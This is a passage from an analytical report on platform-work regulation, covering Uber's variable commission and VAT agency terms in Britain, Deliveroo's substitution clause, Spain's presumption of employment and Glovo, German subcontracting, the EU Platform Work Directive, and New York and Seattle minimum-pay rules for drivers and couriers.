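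Uber's average share per trip can stay the same while Uber keeps more money. Suppose it carries two passengers, one paying £10 and the other £40. At a flat 25 per cent, it keeps £12.50. If it takes 10 per cent of the lower fare and 40 per cent of the higher one, its average share per trip is still 25 per cent, but it keeps £17, or 34 per cent of the total. Binns and colleagues found that Uber took a larger share of higher fares. On some trips it took more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

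The last row of the table probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. Its "before" figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and the researchers say Uber charged only 20 per cent commission until 2021. They also mention no inflation adjustment for this row, although prices rose sharply between the two periods.

The study's evidence on predictability is weaker still. The researchers trained a statistical model on each year's trips and tested how well it predicted pay in later years. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The model trained on 2022 scored minus 54 on 2023, but models trained on 2016 and 2017 scored 0.68 and 0.79 on 2023, so the 2022 model's failure is weak evidence that drivers' experience had become useless. Uber changed what one fare field in its records meant in February 2022 and apparently changed it back a year later, which may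 explain some of the failure. A model trained on 2023 predicted 2024 well, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Their sample is also small compared with Uber's 100,000 British drivers, and drivers who ask a campaign group for help may be unhappier than most. These limits matter most for the pay figures. They matter less for the variation in Uber's share, which is a direct result of the new system, and Uber does not deny it.

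Uber's spokesman had earlier told the BBC that very high shares were not typical once averaged over a week, and that its share had been stable for years. Andrew Brem, who runs Uber in Britain, has since said in TaxiPoint's *INSIDE UBER'S UK SHAKE-UP* that Uber's share of a fare ranges "from virtually zero to almost half" but soon averages out, and that flexible prices lead to more completed trips. More trips would help drivers only if trips grew faster than the number of drivers, and the rise in waiting time suggests that they did not. Drivers can now see Uber's average share for each week, but still not its share of each trip.

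The dispute has moved to the Netherlands, where Uber's parent company for these contracts is based. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reported in September that Worker Info Exchange International had sued in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The group claims that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, two years before dynamic pricing reached London.

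### Uber becomes the drivers' agent outside London

In January 2026 Uber changed its model outside London for tax reasons, adopting much the same arrangement that the Supreme Court had refused to recognise in 2021.

Value added tax (VAT) is a 20 per cent sales tax. A minicab company that sells rides directly to passengers owes VAT on the whole fare, while a company that acts as the driver's agent owes it only on its own fee. The driver owes VAT on the rest only if registered for the tax, and most drivers' sales are below the £90,000 a year above which registration is compulsory.

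London operators cannot use the cheaper agency arrangement. The Supreme Court had questioned whether the city's licensing law allowed it, and in December 2021 the High Court ruled that operators there must contract directly with passengers (Tax Adviser's *Private hire operators*). Agency remained lawful in the rest of England and Wales after a later Supreme Court case, *Uber v Sefton*, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint.

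Uber had reduced its VAT bill by using a scheme meant for tour operators that taxed only its margin. The government closed the scheme to minicab companies on 2 January 2026 and expected this to raise £700 million a year, according to its announcement, *Black cabs backed with fairer tax system*. Suppose a driver receives £15 for a trip and Uber's fee is £5. If Uber sells the ride, VAT adds £4 and the passenger pays £24. If Uber is the agent of a driver below the VAT threshold, VAT applies only to the fee, so it adds £1 and the passenger pays £21.

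Uber therefore changed its terms so that drivers outside London contract directly with passengers. Drivers had to accept by 5 January or risk losing access to the app, and the new terms allowed Uber to take between 3 and 49 per cent of a fare (TaxiPoint's *DEVASTATING IMPACT*). The App Drivers and Couriers Union called for a 15 per cent cap. Uber told City AM that the new model had not changed the portion it kept or introduced variable commission (*Uber drivers plot exodus as platform swerves 'taxi tax'*). The Oxford data support Uber's claim about variable commission, since its share already varied about as widely in 2023 and 2024.

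Drivers keep worker status under the new terms, which Uber maintains through an agreement with the GMB union. Outside London, however, they now receive their 12.07 per cent holiday pay as a discount on Uber's service fee. Uber also sets that fee, so drivers cannot easily check what the discount is worth.

In the new contract, drivers authorise Uber to act as their agent, an authorisation that was missing in 2021. This would probably not defeat a claim for worker status, because the judges looked beyond the written terms to how the app worked, and Uber still sets the fares. A driver in Leeds is therefore a business that has appointed Uber as its agent for VAT purposes, and a worker under Uber's control for minimum pay. Unlike an ordinary principal, the driver cannot tell Uber what price to charge.

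### Deliveroo's substitution clause

In November 2016 the Independent Workers Union of Great Britain sought the right to bargain for Deliveroo riders in Camden and Kentish Town, in north London. It applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can require an employer to recognise a union. In May 2017, shortly before the committee heard the case, Deliveroo gave the riders a new contract. Its substitution clause let them send someone else to do a job without asking permission, unless Deliveroo had previously ended that person's contract for a serious breach.

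The committee rejected the union's application that November, and the union lost every appeal, the last at the UK Supreme Court in *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023). Riders' right to send a substitute was critical because it applied both before and after they accepted a delivery (Freeths' *Trade union not recognised in respect of Deliveroo workers*). Deliveroo did not police the use of substitutes, punish riders for using them, or end contracts over low acceptance rates (Penningtons Manches Cooper's *No collective bargaining rights for Deliveroo drivers* (2023)).

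The timing of the new contract looks suspicious, and British courts ignore substitution clauses that exist only on paper. In *Autoclenz v Belcher* (2011), car cleaners had signed contracts that allowed them to send substitutes, but everyone understood that they had to do the work themselves. The Supreme Court upheld their claim to be workers. In Deliveroo's case, the committee examined how the new terms operated in practice (New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2023)) and concluded that the right was genuine. A company can therefore benefit from rewriting its contract during a dispute, provided that it changes its practice too.

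The strongest objection is that the substitution clause decided the status of riders who had little use for it. A rider who does not want a job can decline it, so few have any reason to find a replacement. But a rider who can accept a job and then pass it to someone the company has never met has not promised to do it personally, and that promise is a large part of what distinguishes a worker from a delivery business.

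The judges decided only that the riders lacked the "employment relationship" that the European Convention on Human Rights requires for trade-union rights, so the union could not use the statutory recognition process (Cloisters' *A blow*). They did not rule on a minimum-wage claim, and Deliveroo remained free to recognise a union voluntarily.

### From substitutes to face checks

The clause also meant that Deliveroo did not need to know who was delivering the food. The company checked that account holders had permission to work in Britain, but it left them to check and pay their own substitutes. A person without permission could not open an account but could rent someone else's, and a trade in accounts developed on social media. Renters had little protection, because Deliveroo paid the account holder, who could keep the money.

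Ministers began to press the delivery companies publicly in 2023, arguing that unchecked substitution encouraged illegal working. Deliveroo kept its substitution clause, which was its best evidence that riders were independent, but in 2024 it began to require substitutes to register and prove their right to work. In summer 2025, after further talks with the Home Office, Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat agreed to make more use of face checks. Their apps ask whoever is working to take a selfie, which software compares with the photo on file. Parliament also passed a law in 2025 to extend right-to-work checks to gig work.

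Deliveroo thus had to monitor riders' identities more closely to keep a clause that showed how little it controlled them. Identity checks can also harm riders who have done nothing wrong. In 2021 Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, after its software failed to match his selfies with his photo. Uber Eats settled his discrimination claim in 2024.

The checks also weaken the evidence that helped Deliveroo win, because the company now polices the use of substitutes. Deliveroo could reply that it is only enforcing immigration rules, but that argument is doubtful after *Aslam*, where the judges refused to discount control that the law required. It has a stronger argument that riders still choose whom to send. A rider who can pick any registered, eligible person still does not have to do the work personally.

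Deliveroo may have to defend the clause under different rules. In autumn 2026 the government proposed making it harder for companies to argue that their workforce is self-employed, which could encourage group claims against app companies (Law360's *UK Seeks To Make Worker Status Harder To Deny*).

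## Spain and the European Union: a presumption of employment

A presumption of employment treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Spain adopted one for delivery couriers in 2021. A European Union directive then required every member state to have one for platform work by 2 December 2026, and only four states met the deadline. Most of the European evidence on how companies react therefore comes from Spain. The largest delivery company there, Glovo, redesigned its app and kept using contractors for more than three years.

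### How the burden of proof moves

A presumption of employment shifts the burden of proof from the worker to the company. In an ordinary lawsuit, a courier has to prove employment and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the courier believes that an app sends fewer orders to people who decline too many, for example, the company has the records that would show whether this is true, and the courier has a few screenshots. Under a presumption, the courier only has to prove a few basic facts, such as that the app assigns the orders and tracks each delivery. The company then has to prove that the courier is genuinely independent, and loses if it can't.

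The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) justifies placing the burden of proof on platforms because they have a complete overview of the relevant facts, in particular their own algorithms. The presumption doesn't change the definition of an employee. It matters most in close cases, and a company with good evidence can still rebut it.

The ABC test in the United States presumes employment from the outset, while Spain's presumption applies only if the company organises, directs and controls the work. Under *Ley 12/2021*, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2021), a company can do this directly, indirectly or implicitly, including through algorithmic management. The law's preamble describes a courier's freedom as "only apparent" if using it affects the courier's job, volume of work or other conditions. On that reasoning, an app that lets couriers refuse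 orders and then sends them fewer would not give them real freedom.

The law built largely on existing rules. Spain's labour code already contained a general presumption of employment, and the Supreme Court had ruled in September 2020 that a Glovo rider was an employee. In March 2021 the government, the main unions and the main employers' federations agreed to write the court's reasoning into the code. The new presumption took effect on 12 August 2021 and covers only couriers, not ride-hailing drivers or cleaners. The same law gave works councils (elected staff representatives) a right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

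### How the companies responded

At the end of 2019 Glovo had 40 per cent of the Spanish market, Just Eat 33 per cent and Uber Eats 17 per cent, according to *Riders on the Storm* (Dolado, Jáñez and Wellschmied, 2025). Deliveroo shared the rest with several smaller companies.

Deliveroo left Spain, where it had more than 3,000 riders. Its small market share probably made leaving easier, so the law may not have been the only reason.

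Just Eat hired its riders on fixed weekly schedules and hourly pay. A collective agreement guaranteed them €15,200 a year, four weeks of holiday and a working day of no more than nine hours. By 2023 the company had 39 per cent of the market, so employing riders evidently did not ruin it. However, Just Eat also passes orders to restaurants that do their own deliveries, so it needs fewer riders than a rival of the same size.

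Uber Eats turned to subcontractors, which employed the couriers while the Uber Eats app sent them orders. Dolado and colleagues report that it also kept some independent contractors.

Glovo moved only about 2,000 of its roughly 12,000 couriers onto employment contracts, according to *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026), and rebuilt its app for the others. The version the Supreme Court examined in 2020 scored couriers and gave those with high scores first choice of shifts. In the new version, couriers could log in whenever they liked, decline orders and adjust the price of a delivery. Uber had made similar changes in California a year and a half earlier.

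Glovo argued that people with these freedoms were self-employed. The EU's Court of Justice had given this view some support in a case about the parcel company Yodel, accepting that a driver could be self-employed if he could decline deliveries, use subcontractors, work for others and set his own hours. Spanish courts rejected Glovo's argument because a rider who could log in at any time still depended on its software for every order, and Glovo still ran the service that customers paid for.

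Free log-in also has a drawback for riders. Without booked shifts, nothing limits how many work at once, and riders paid by the order earn less per hour when more of them are waiting.

### What resistance cost Glovo

Spain fined Glovo €79 million in 2022 for unpaid social security contributions and other payments (Reuters' *Delivery Hero Faces €100m Earnings Hit As It Hires Spanish Riders*). The fine covered 2018 to 2021, mostly before the presumption existed, so inspectors could already pursue the company under the older rules. A second fine of €56.7 million followed in January 2023. The labour ministry said it was for failing to employ riders and for giving work to migrants without permits, according to ABC News' *Drivers for Spanish food delivery app Glovo will become full-time employees*. By early 2025 the fines totalled more than €200 million.

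In December 2024 Delivery Hero, Glovo's German owner, announced that Glovo would employ its Spanish riders "to avoid further legal uncertainties". Delivery Hero expected the change to reduce its 2025 earnings by about €100 million, and its shares fell by more than 9 per cent that morning. It also raised its estimate of the old model's possible cost in contributions, fines and tax claims from €330–550 million to €440–770 million (WageIndicator's *Glovo decides to move to employment based model* (2024)).

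These figures allow a rough test of whether Glovo saved money by resisting the presumption, which had applied for 40 months when the company gave in. If employing the riders would have cost €100 million a year throughout, Glovo saved about €330 million by waiting, less than even the low estimate of its liabilities. The comparison is imperfect because the liabilities may include earlier years and the €100 million may already be net of savings Glovo planned elsewhere. Glovo also kept its market lead while rivals bore the cost of employment, and in 2021 it could not know how large its liabilities would be.

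Glovo's liabilities are still not final. Spain's social security system has claimed about €450 million, and some estimates put the company's total liabilities at €520–860 million, according to Euro Weekly News' *Glovo reaffirms commitment to Spain* (2025). In June 2025 the EU separately fined Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million under competition law, in a case unrelated to the riders' status.

The presumption made it harder for Glovo to win in court, but it did not force the company to change while the cases continued. A rule about proof changes a company's conduct only if inspectors bring cases and the penalties exceed what the company saves by not complying. Glovo's penalties took more than three years to reach that size.

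### Jobs and pay

By the simplest counts, the law looks successful. Spain had about 25,000 riders just before it took effect and about 35,000 by 2024. The number of riders with employment contracts doubled within a year, from 5,500 to about 11,000, and the share of those contracts that were permanent rose from 73 to 98 per cent. Neither trend is due to the law alone, because demand for delivered food was growing in most countries and a separate Spanish reform restricted temporary contracts in the same period.

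Dolado and colleagues built an economic model to separate the law's effect from general growth. In the model, fines make each order more expensive for platforms that use contractors, so those platforms handle fewer orders. Their riders wait longer between jobs and earn 7 per cent less per hour, and some look for jobs as employees instead. Platforms that employ riders create more vacancies, but not enough to meet the demand. The proportion of riders working as contractors falls by nearly 13 percentage points and the proportion working as employees rises by 6, so total employment is 7 points lower than it would have been without the law. Average hourly pay falls by 3 per cent. Employees' pay does not rise, because contracting has become a worse alternative, which weakens their bargaining position.

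The actual number of riders grew by 40 per cent, so the model implies that the sector would have grown faster without the law. How much faster is uncertain, because the economists had little official data and relied partly on their own survey of 162 riders, whom they reached through personal contacts and Facebook. The model also describes a market in which some platforms resist and pay fines, so it does not measure what happened after Glovo switched in 2025. Dolado and colleagues described the reform's results more favourably in a revised version from July 2025.

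The paper also tests a remedy, a payroll tax cut for platforms that employ their riders. Cutting the usual 29 per cent rate by 9 percentage points would leave riders as well off as before the law. Preserving the number of jobs would take a cut of 21 points, to 8 per cent, and taxpayers would then cover much of the cost of reclassification.

After the switch, Glovo directly employed more than 14,000 riders in 2025. The union CCOO estimates that another 20,000 work in subcontracted fleets, which it calls shell companies (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). If the union is right, nearly 60 per cent of Glovo's couriers work for subcontractors. Spain's social security system has not confirmed the union's estimate.

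In 2026 Glovo cut jobs in smaller towns, saying this was "necessary to avoid closure", and Spanish unions called a three-day strike. Employment probably made quiet towns harder to serve, because Glovo now had to pay its riders for waiting time. But the employees also had protection that contractors would have lacked. According to Eurofound's *Glovo, Internal restructuring in Spain* (2026), the unions negotiated severance pay of at least 37 days' wages per year of service and kept nine cities open.

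Employment also changed how companies managed couriers. *An incomplete double movement* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, drew on 36 interviews between 2022 and 2024 with couriers and dispatchers at Just Eat and Uber Eats, union leaders and labour inspectors. It found that couriers had gained fixed salaries, paid leave and social protection, but they also reported unwanted part-time contracts, more outsourcing and closer surveillance. The sample relied on personal referrals and left out Glovo, so it cannot show how common these problems were.

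The law may explain the surveillance. Once couriers are employees, the company no longer has a legal reason to limit its control over them, and hourly pay gives it a new reason to monitor how they spend each hour.

### Germany: employees of another company

A presumption of employment can establish that a courier is an employee without identifying the employer. Identifying the employer is the main problem in Germany, where most delivery couriers already have employment contracts, often with a subcontractor. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery and supports a ban on it.

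Uber Eats entered Germany in 2021 and used only subcontractors. Wolt employed its couriers directly at first but soon replaced many of them with subcontracted ones. Lieferando began to do the same in 2025 and cut about 2,000 courier jobs. Just Eat, which belongs to the same group, had responded to the Spanish law by hiring. Among the large food and grocery apps, only Flink still employs all its couriers, according to *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices in Germany's Location-Based Platforms*, an article based on research by Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions on platforms.

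The platform's app still allocates orders, monitors performance and influences what couriers earn. The subcontractor signs the contracts, pays the wages and is responsible for holidays and safety. FedEx and Amazon also use this arrangement for parcel delivery in the United States. Some subcontractors pass the work on to other companies, and couriers may not know which one employs them.

Companies subcontract for cost and flexibility, and also to avoid the risk of misclassification. German law has no clear list of criteria for false self-employment, and a company that misclassifies workers can face back payments and penalties. Subcontracting removes that risk while letting the company keep control of the work. Stricter rules against contractor status can therefore make subcontracting more attractive, as they seem to have done for Uber Eats in Spain.

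Fairwork's researchers found couriers who earned less than the minimum wage because they were paid per delivery and not for waiting time. Some worked up to 15 hours a day. Many had "mini-jobs", contracts that cap earnings at €603 a month and exempt the employer from some contributions. At the 2026 minimum wage of €13.90 an hour, that covers about 43 hours. A courier who works 200 hours a month should earn €2,780, but the subcontractor can declare €603 and pay the rest in cash, without contributions towards the courier's pension or health insurance. Some workers said that platforms had deleted their accounts when they tried to form a works council. The findings come from interviews and desk research, so they are better evidence of how the abuses work than of how common they are.

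One proposed remedy would make platforms liable for unpaid wages and contributions at their subcontractors, as German law already does in construction and parcel delivery. The money would be easier to recover, but a courier would still have to report the violation and trace a chain of companies. A stricter proposal would require platforms to employ couriers directly. It has a precedent in the meat industry, where Germany banned subcontracting in 2020. *Die Essenslieferdienste waren auf der Tagesordnung im Bundesrat* (Sell, 2026) describes the growing support for this proposal. In September 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, backed it for food delivery.

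A ban limited to food delivery would not cover ride-hailing, where Uber and Bolt work through licensed fleet operators. It would also raise the platforms' costs, and the Spanish estimates suggest that couriers would bear part of those costs through fewer jobs.

### The EU directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and the European Commission estimates that one in five is misclassified, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

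The presumption applies where facts indicate "direction and control" under national law and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. There is no common list of such facts, so the same app could face a presumption in one country and not in another. How the work is actually done, including the platform's use of automated systems, counts for more than the contract. Courts must be able to order platforms to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential. Authorities that suspect misclassification must act without waiting for a worker to complain.

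The European Union's directive does not require states to apply the presumption in tax, criminal or social security cases. A country that adopted only the minimum could therefore omit it from social security cases, the source of Glovo's largest known bill. The presumption also does not apply to periods before 2 December 2026, which limits the back payments companies might otherwise face.

The directive covers subcontracting in one short article. Member states must give people who work through intermediaries the same level of protection as those with a direct contract, using joint liability "where appropriate". Under joint liability, a worker can claim the full amount owed from either the platform or the intermediary. Germany could comply by banning subcontracting, by making platforms liable, or perhaps by adopting a weaker measure.

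### Rules that do not depend on status

The directive's rules on algorithmic management apply partly to the self-employed as well.

| Rule | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| No processing of data on emotions or private conversations, no data collection outside work, no predicting union activity | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of automated systems, including the main parameters and their relative importance | Yes | Yes |
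| A human must decide to restrict, suspend or close an account | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of automated decisions, and a reply within two weeks to a request for review | Yes | Yes, except "business users" |
| Assessment of safety risks, and no undue pressure from automated systems | Yes | No |
| Consultation of workers' representatives before major changes to the systems | Yes | No |

This division exists because one part of the EU's treaties lets it set working conditions for employees, and another lets it protect everyone's personal data. The data rules therefore cover every courier whose data the app processes, while the safety and consultation rules cover only employees. Representatives of the self-employed can use some of the disclosure and review rights, but only to protect personal data.

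The exception for business users could be large. It refers to a 2019 regulation that protects businesses selling to consumers through online platforms. A driver who contracts directly with passengers, as Uber's terms now provide in Britain outside London, might count as a business user. An EU driver in that position would still be entitled to a human decision before losing an account, but might not have the directive's right to a review afterwards.

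The ban on biometric identification prevents a platform from comparing a courier's face with a database of many people. The platform may still compare a selfie with the courier's own stored photo if other law allows it. Deliveroo and its rivals use this kind of check in Britain against account renting.

The directive requires a human to decide on suspensions but sets no minimum time per case, so a reviewer who handles 400 in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Platforms must train their oversight staff and give them the authority to override the software. The penalties may matter more, since breaches of the directive's data rules carry the same maximum fines as breaches of EU data-protection law. In August 2026, before the directive's deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for removing drivers through automated systems.

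The study of Just Eat and Uber Eats found that the Spanish right to information about algorithms had been ineffective. The directive's version is stronger because platforms must inform individual workers as well as their representatives, and must do so before changing the systems. Representatives can also hire an expert, at the company's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

These data rules affect app design differently from a presumption of employment. Glovo tried to avoid an employer's duties by letting riders log in freely and adjust prices. The same redesign would not remove the duty to explain how the app allocates orders, because that duty applies to contractors too. A company could avoid it only by giving up automated monitoring and decisions, since the directive defines a platform partly by its use of them. But the data rules do not give self-employed couriers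 the minimum wage or sick pay that employees get.

### Four states on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had not published a draft. Spain also missed the deadline, although it already had a presumption of employment for couriers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), published the day after the deadline, reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

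A directive binds governments, and a worker generally cannot enforce one against a private company until it becomes national law. German couriers therefore still cannot rely on such a presumption. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. By December 2029 the Commission must review how the new rules are working, with particular attention to subcontracting and whether the presumption is effective.

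## New York and Seattle: minimum pay without employee status

New York and Seattle set minimum pay for app workers without deciding whether they are employees. New York began with ride-hailing drivers in February 2019 and added restaurant couriers in December 2023. Seattle's minimum for delivery work took effect in January 2024.

A city that sets minimum pay for platform workers has to choose which hours count, because a driver can spend almost as long waiting for a job as doing one. Uber left waiting time out of the guarantee it gave British drivers after losing *Aslam*. New York counted waiting time in its rules and Seattle did not, and the companies redesigned their apps differently in the two cities.

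### New York's formula for drivers

New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission sets minimum pay for each trip. The company must pay a rate per mile, which covers the car, fuel and insurance, and a rate per minute, which is the driver's income. Both apply only while a passenger is in the car. To compensate drivers for the rest of their shift, the formula divides each rate by the utilisation rate, defined here as the share of all drivers' logged-in time spent carrying passengers. Driving to a pickup counts as unused time.

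Minimum for a trip = (miles × rate per mile ÷ utilisation) + (minutes × rate per minute ÷ utilisation)

In 2019 the rates were $0.631 a mile and $0.287 a minute, and the utilisation rate was 58 per cent. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes comes to $4.73 for distance and $8.61 for time, and dividing the $13.34 total by 0.58 gives minimum pay of $23.00. At a utilisation rate of 53 per cent, the minimum would be $25.17, about 9 per cent more.

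The per-minute rate works out at $17.22 an hour. The UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023), written for a drivers' union, estimates that the standard results in the same hourly income after expenses. A driver who carries passengers for exactly 58 per cent of the time earns $17.22 for every logged-in hour. A driver who waits longer than average earns less, because the formula uses the average for all drivers instead of each driver's own waiting time.

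### Why companies locked drivers out

The city wanted the formula to reward companies for keeping drivers busy, and its economic advisers expected Uber and Lyft to respond by signing up fewer new drivers. But according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), the companies kept adding drivers for years and then raised utilisation by blocking drivers who were already working, first in 2019 and again in 2024. Uber stopped accepting new drivers in New York in April 2023, largely because of the pay rule, but it already had more drivers than it needed at quiet times.

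Under the 2024 formula, the commission calculated the previous year's utilisation across both companies each January. The formula continued to use 58 per cent if the result was at least 53 per cent, and otherwise switched to the actual figure in March.

Suppose drivers log 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 520 of them. Utilisation is 52 per cent, so at 2019 rates the minimum for the sample trip rises from $23.00 to $25.66. If the companies block drivers for 19 of the 480 unused hours, utilisation becomes 520 out of 981, or just over 53 per cent, and the minimum stays at $23.00. The companies avoid an 11.5 per cent pay rise by removing less than 2 per cent of logged-in time. Drivers may still be sitting in their cars during those 19 hours, but the app no longer records the time.

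Uber began locking drivers out in May 2024, and Lyft told its drivers in June that it would do the same. Nikoloz Tsulukidze, a full-time driver, said he used to make $300 to $350 in ten hours and had just made barely $170, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024). Because the formula used an industry average, Uber complained that it was paying for Lyft's failure to keep drivers busy, while Lyft argued that the rule favoured Uber. When one company locked drivers out, they could log in to the other's app and wait there, which gave the second company a reason to start its own lockouts.

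Bloomberg's reporters then asked drivers for screenshots and received more than 7,300 from nearly 900 drivers in three weeks. GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts* describes the results. Lockouts happened at practically every hour of the day, and Uber blocked 81 drivers during periods when it had guaranteed them access. More than 430 lockouts occurred near areas with surge pricing, where riders outnumbered drivers.

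The drivers volunteered their screenshots, so the sample can't show how much a typical driver lost. Uber told News 12 for *Bronx rideshare drivers continue to deal with lockouts* that drivers on average earned more, spent more time online and made more trips during the lockouts than a year earlier. Some drivers could still have lost heavily. The lockouts near surge areas are harder to reconcile with Uber's explanation that it restricted access only when demand was low.

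### The city's response

The city first tried negotiation. In July 2024 the taxi commissioner warned that he was preparing tighter rules. Two weeks later the city dropped the threat because the companies had agreed to scale back lockouts (Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024)). Bloomberg's screenshots date from after that deal. Uber stopped the lockouts in early September, and Lyft stopped later.

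In 2025 the commission changed the formula to use fixed utilisation rates, based on the twelve months before the 2024 lockouts. The commission can alter these rates only through a new rule. A company must also give a driver 72 hours' notice before blocking access for a day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours, with exceptions for misconduct, fatigue limits and refusing too many trips. Each breach carries a $500 fine.

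Fixed rates remove most of the incentive for lockouts, but also the incentive to keep drivers busy. If utilisation fell to 45 per cent, drivers would lose income to the extra waiting until the commission acted.

The commission also began to treat time and distance separately. Drivers carry passengers for 53.3 per cent of their time but 68.5 per cent of their miles, because they drive little while waiting. The old formula had therefore overpaid them for empty miles. In August 2025 the minimum fell from $1.414 to $1.241 a mile and rose from $0.605 to $0.659 a minute, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* page. The minimum for a fast 20-mile trip lasting 30 minutes dropped from $46.43 to $44.59, while the minimum for slow trips in traffic rose.

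Since 1 March 2026 the rates have been $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute, including utilisation (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice 26-03* (2026)). The minimum for the trip that came to $23.00 in 2019 is now $30.05. Drivers' weekly income has grown less clearly. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *License Pause Report* (2026) puts median gross earnings at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week, in line with levels since 2021 apart from a modest recent rise.

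### Paying couriers for waiting time

New York's delivery rule covers time on the app more directly. The current minimum is $22.13 an hour before tips, and each company can choose between two ways of applying it:

- **Standard method:** The company pays each courier at least $22.13 for every hour between accepting a delivery and finishing it. Its total pay to all couriers must also reach $22.13 for every hour they are logged in, including waiting.
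- **Alternative method:** The company pays only for delivery time, but at $36.88 an hour, which is $22.13 divided by 60 per cent. With limited exceptions, it can do this only if its couriers spend at least 53 per cent of their logged-in time on deliveries.

The standard method guarantees pay for waiting time to couriers as a group, not to each courier, so a company could meet the total by giving most of the extra money to its busiest couriers.

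Both methods make idle couriers expensive, and the apps responded by keeping far fewer of them. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2025) compares the last full quarter before enforcement with a quarter about two years later.

| Weekly average, restaurant delivery apps | July–September 2023 | April–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on deliveries | 815,000 | 1,026,000 |
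| Hours spent waiting | 1,051,000 | 260,000 |
| Share of time on deliveries | 44 per cent | 80 per cent |
| People who logged in but made no delivery | 31,066 | 2,446 |
| Pay per logged-in hour, before tips | $5.05 | $21.04 |
| Tips per logged-in hour | $5.43 | $2.99 |
| Customer's fees per delivery | $4.92 | $6.98 |
| Deliveries | 2.63 million | 3.27 million |

The apps cut waiting time mainly by offering couriers scheduled shifts and limiting how often they could log in without one. Uber and Lyft had warned in California that paying for waiting time would lead to schedules, and in New York it did, although couriers could still choose their shifts. The rule did not change couriers' contractor status, but it led the apps to make that status harder to defend, because shifts are evidence of employment under most classification tests.

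The department enforces the rule it is assessing. Its figures also have no comparison city, so some of the growth in deliveries might have happened anyway. But hourly pay quadrupled, which is far too much for general growth to explain. The figures show less about the couriers who can no longer log in whenever they like. The number who made at least one delivery a week fell by 6 per cent, though the department suggests this may only mean that couriers now use fewer apps at once.

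The rule does not protect couriers from losing their accounts. A city report in October 2026 found that pay had risen but deactivations and unsafe conditions persisted, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Delivery* page.

### Tips after checkout

Tips do not count towards New York's minimum. In the week the city began enforcing it, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tip prompt from checkout to screens shown after ordering, but only in New York. The average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 to $0.93 per delivery within a week, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*.

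The apps had also raised their service fees to cover the new pay, and asking for tips after checkout made the upfront cost of an order look lower (Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026)). The later prompt probably caused much of the fall in tips, since apps that kept the tipping option at checkout still averaged $2.17 a delivery, though higher fees might also have made customers less generous.

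The department estimates that couriers lost $554 million in tips by June 2025. DoorDash called the report "flat out wrong". Across all the restaurant apps, couriers gained $17.6 million a week in pay and lost $6.3 million a week in tips, so the lost tips offset about 36 per cent of the gain.

Since 26 January 2026 New York City has required apps to offer a tip before or during checkout, with a preset option of at least 10 per cent and a box for any other amount. Uber Eats and DoorDash had sued to stop the requirement. The department reported in *Delivery apps tried to take away workers’ tips* (2026) that the average tip rose from $1.18 in the four weeks before the change to $2.29 in the four weeks after it. Tips remain below the 2023 level partly because the law does not require the old design. The two apps have at times suggested tips below 10 per cent by default in New York while using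 higher defaults elsewhere.

### Seattle's minimum for each delivery

Seattle set its minimum pay for each task. From 13 January 2024, companies had to pay at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile for engaged time, with a minimum of $5 per offer. A 20-minute, 3-mile delivery therefore paid at least $11.02 before tips. The minimum did not cover time spent waiting between deliveries.

DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders. Instacart and Uber Eats also stopped customers from tipping at checkout.

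*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) measured how couriers' earnings changed after Seattle's law took effect. It used data for Washington State from August 2023 to July 2024, collected by Gridwise, an app that gig workers use to track their income across several platforms. The economists compared couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle before the law with couriers who had worked elsewhere in the state, where no minimum for delivery applied. They excluded couriers who had worked only in the area around Seattle, because they could easily have started working in the city. The two groups' earnings had followed similar trends before the law.

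The main results concern couriers who had been doing more than about 20 deliveries a month.

| Seattle couriers | Average before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.87 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.12 | −$1.51 |
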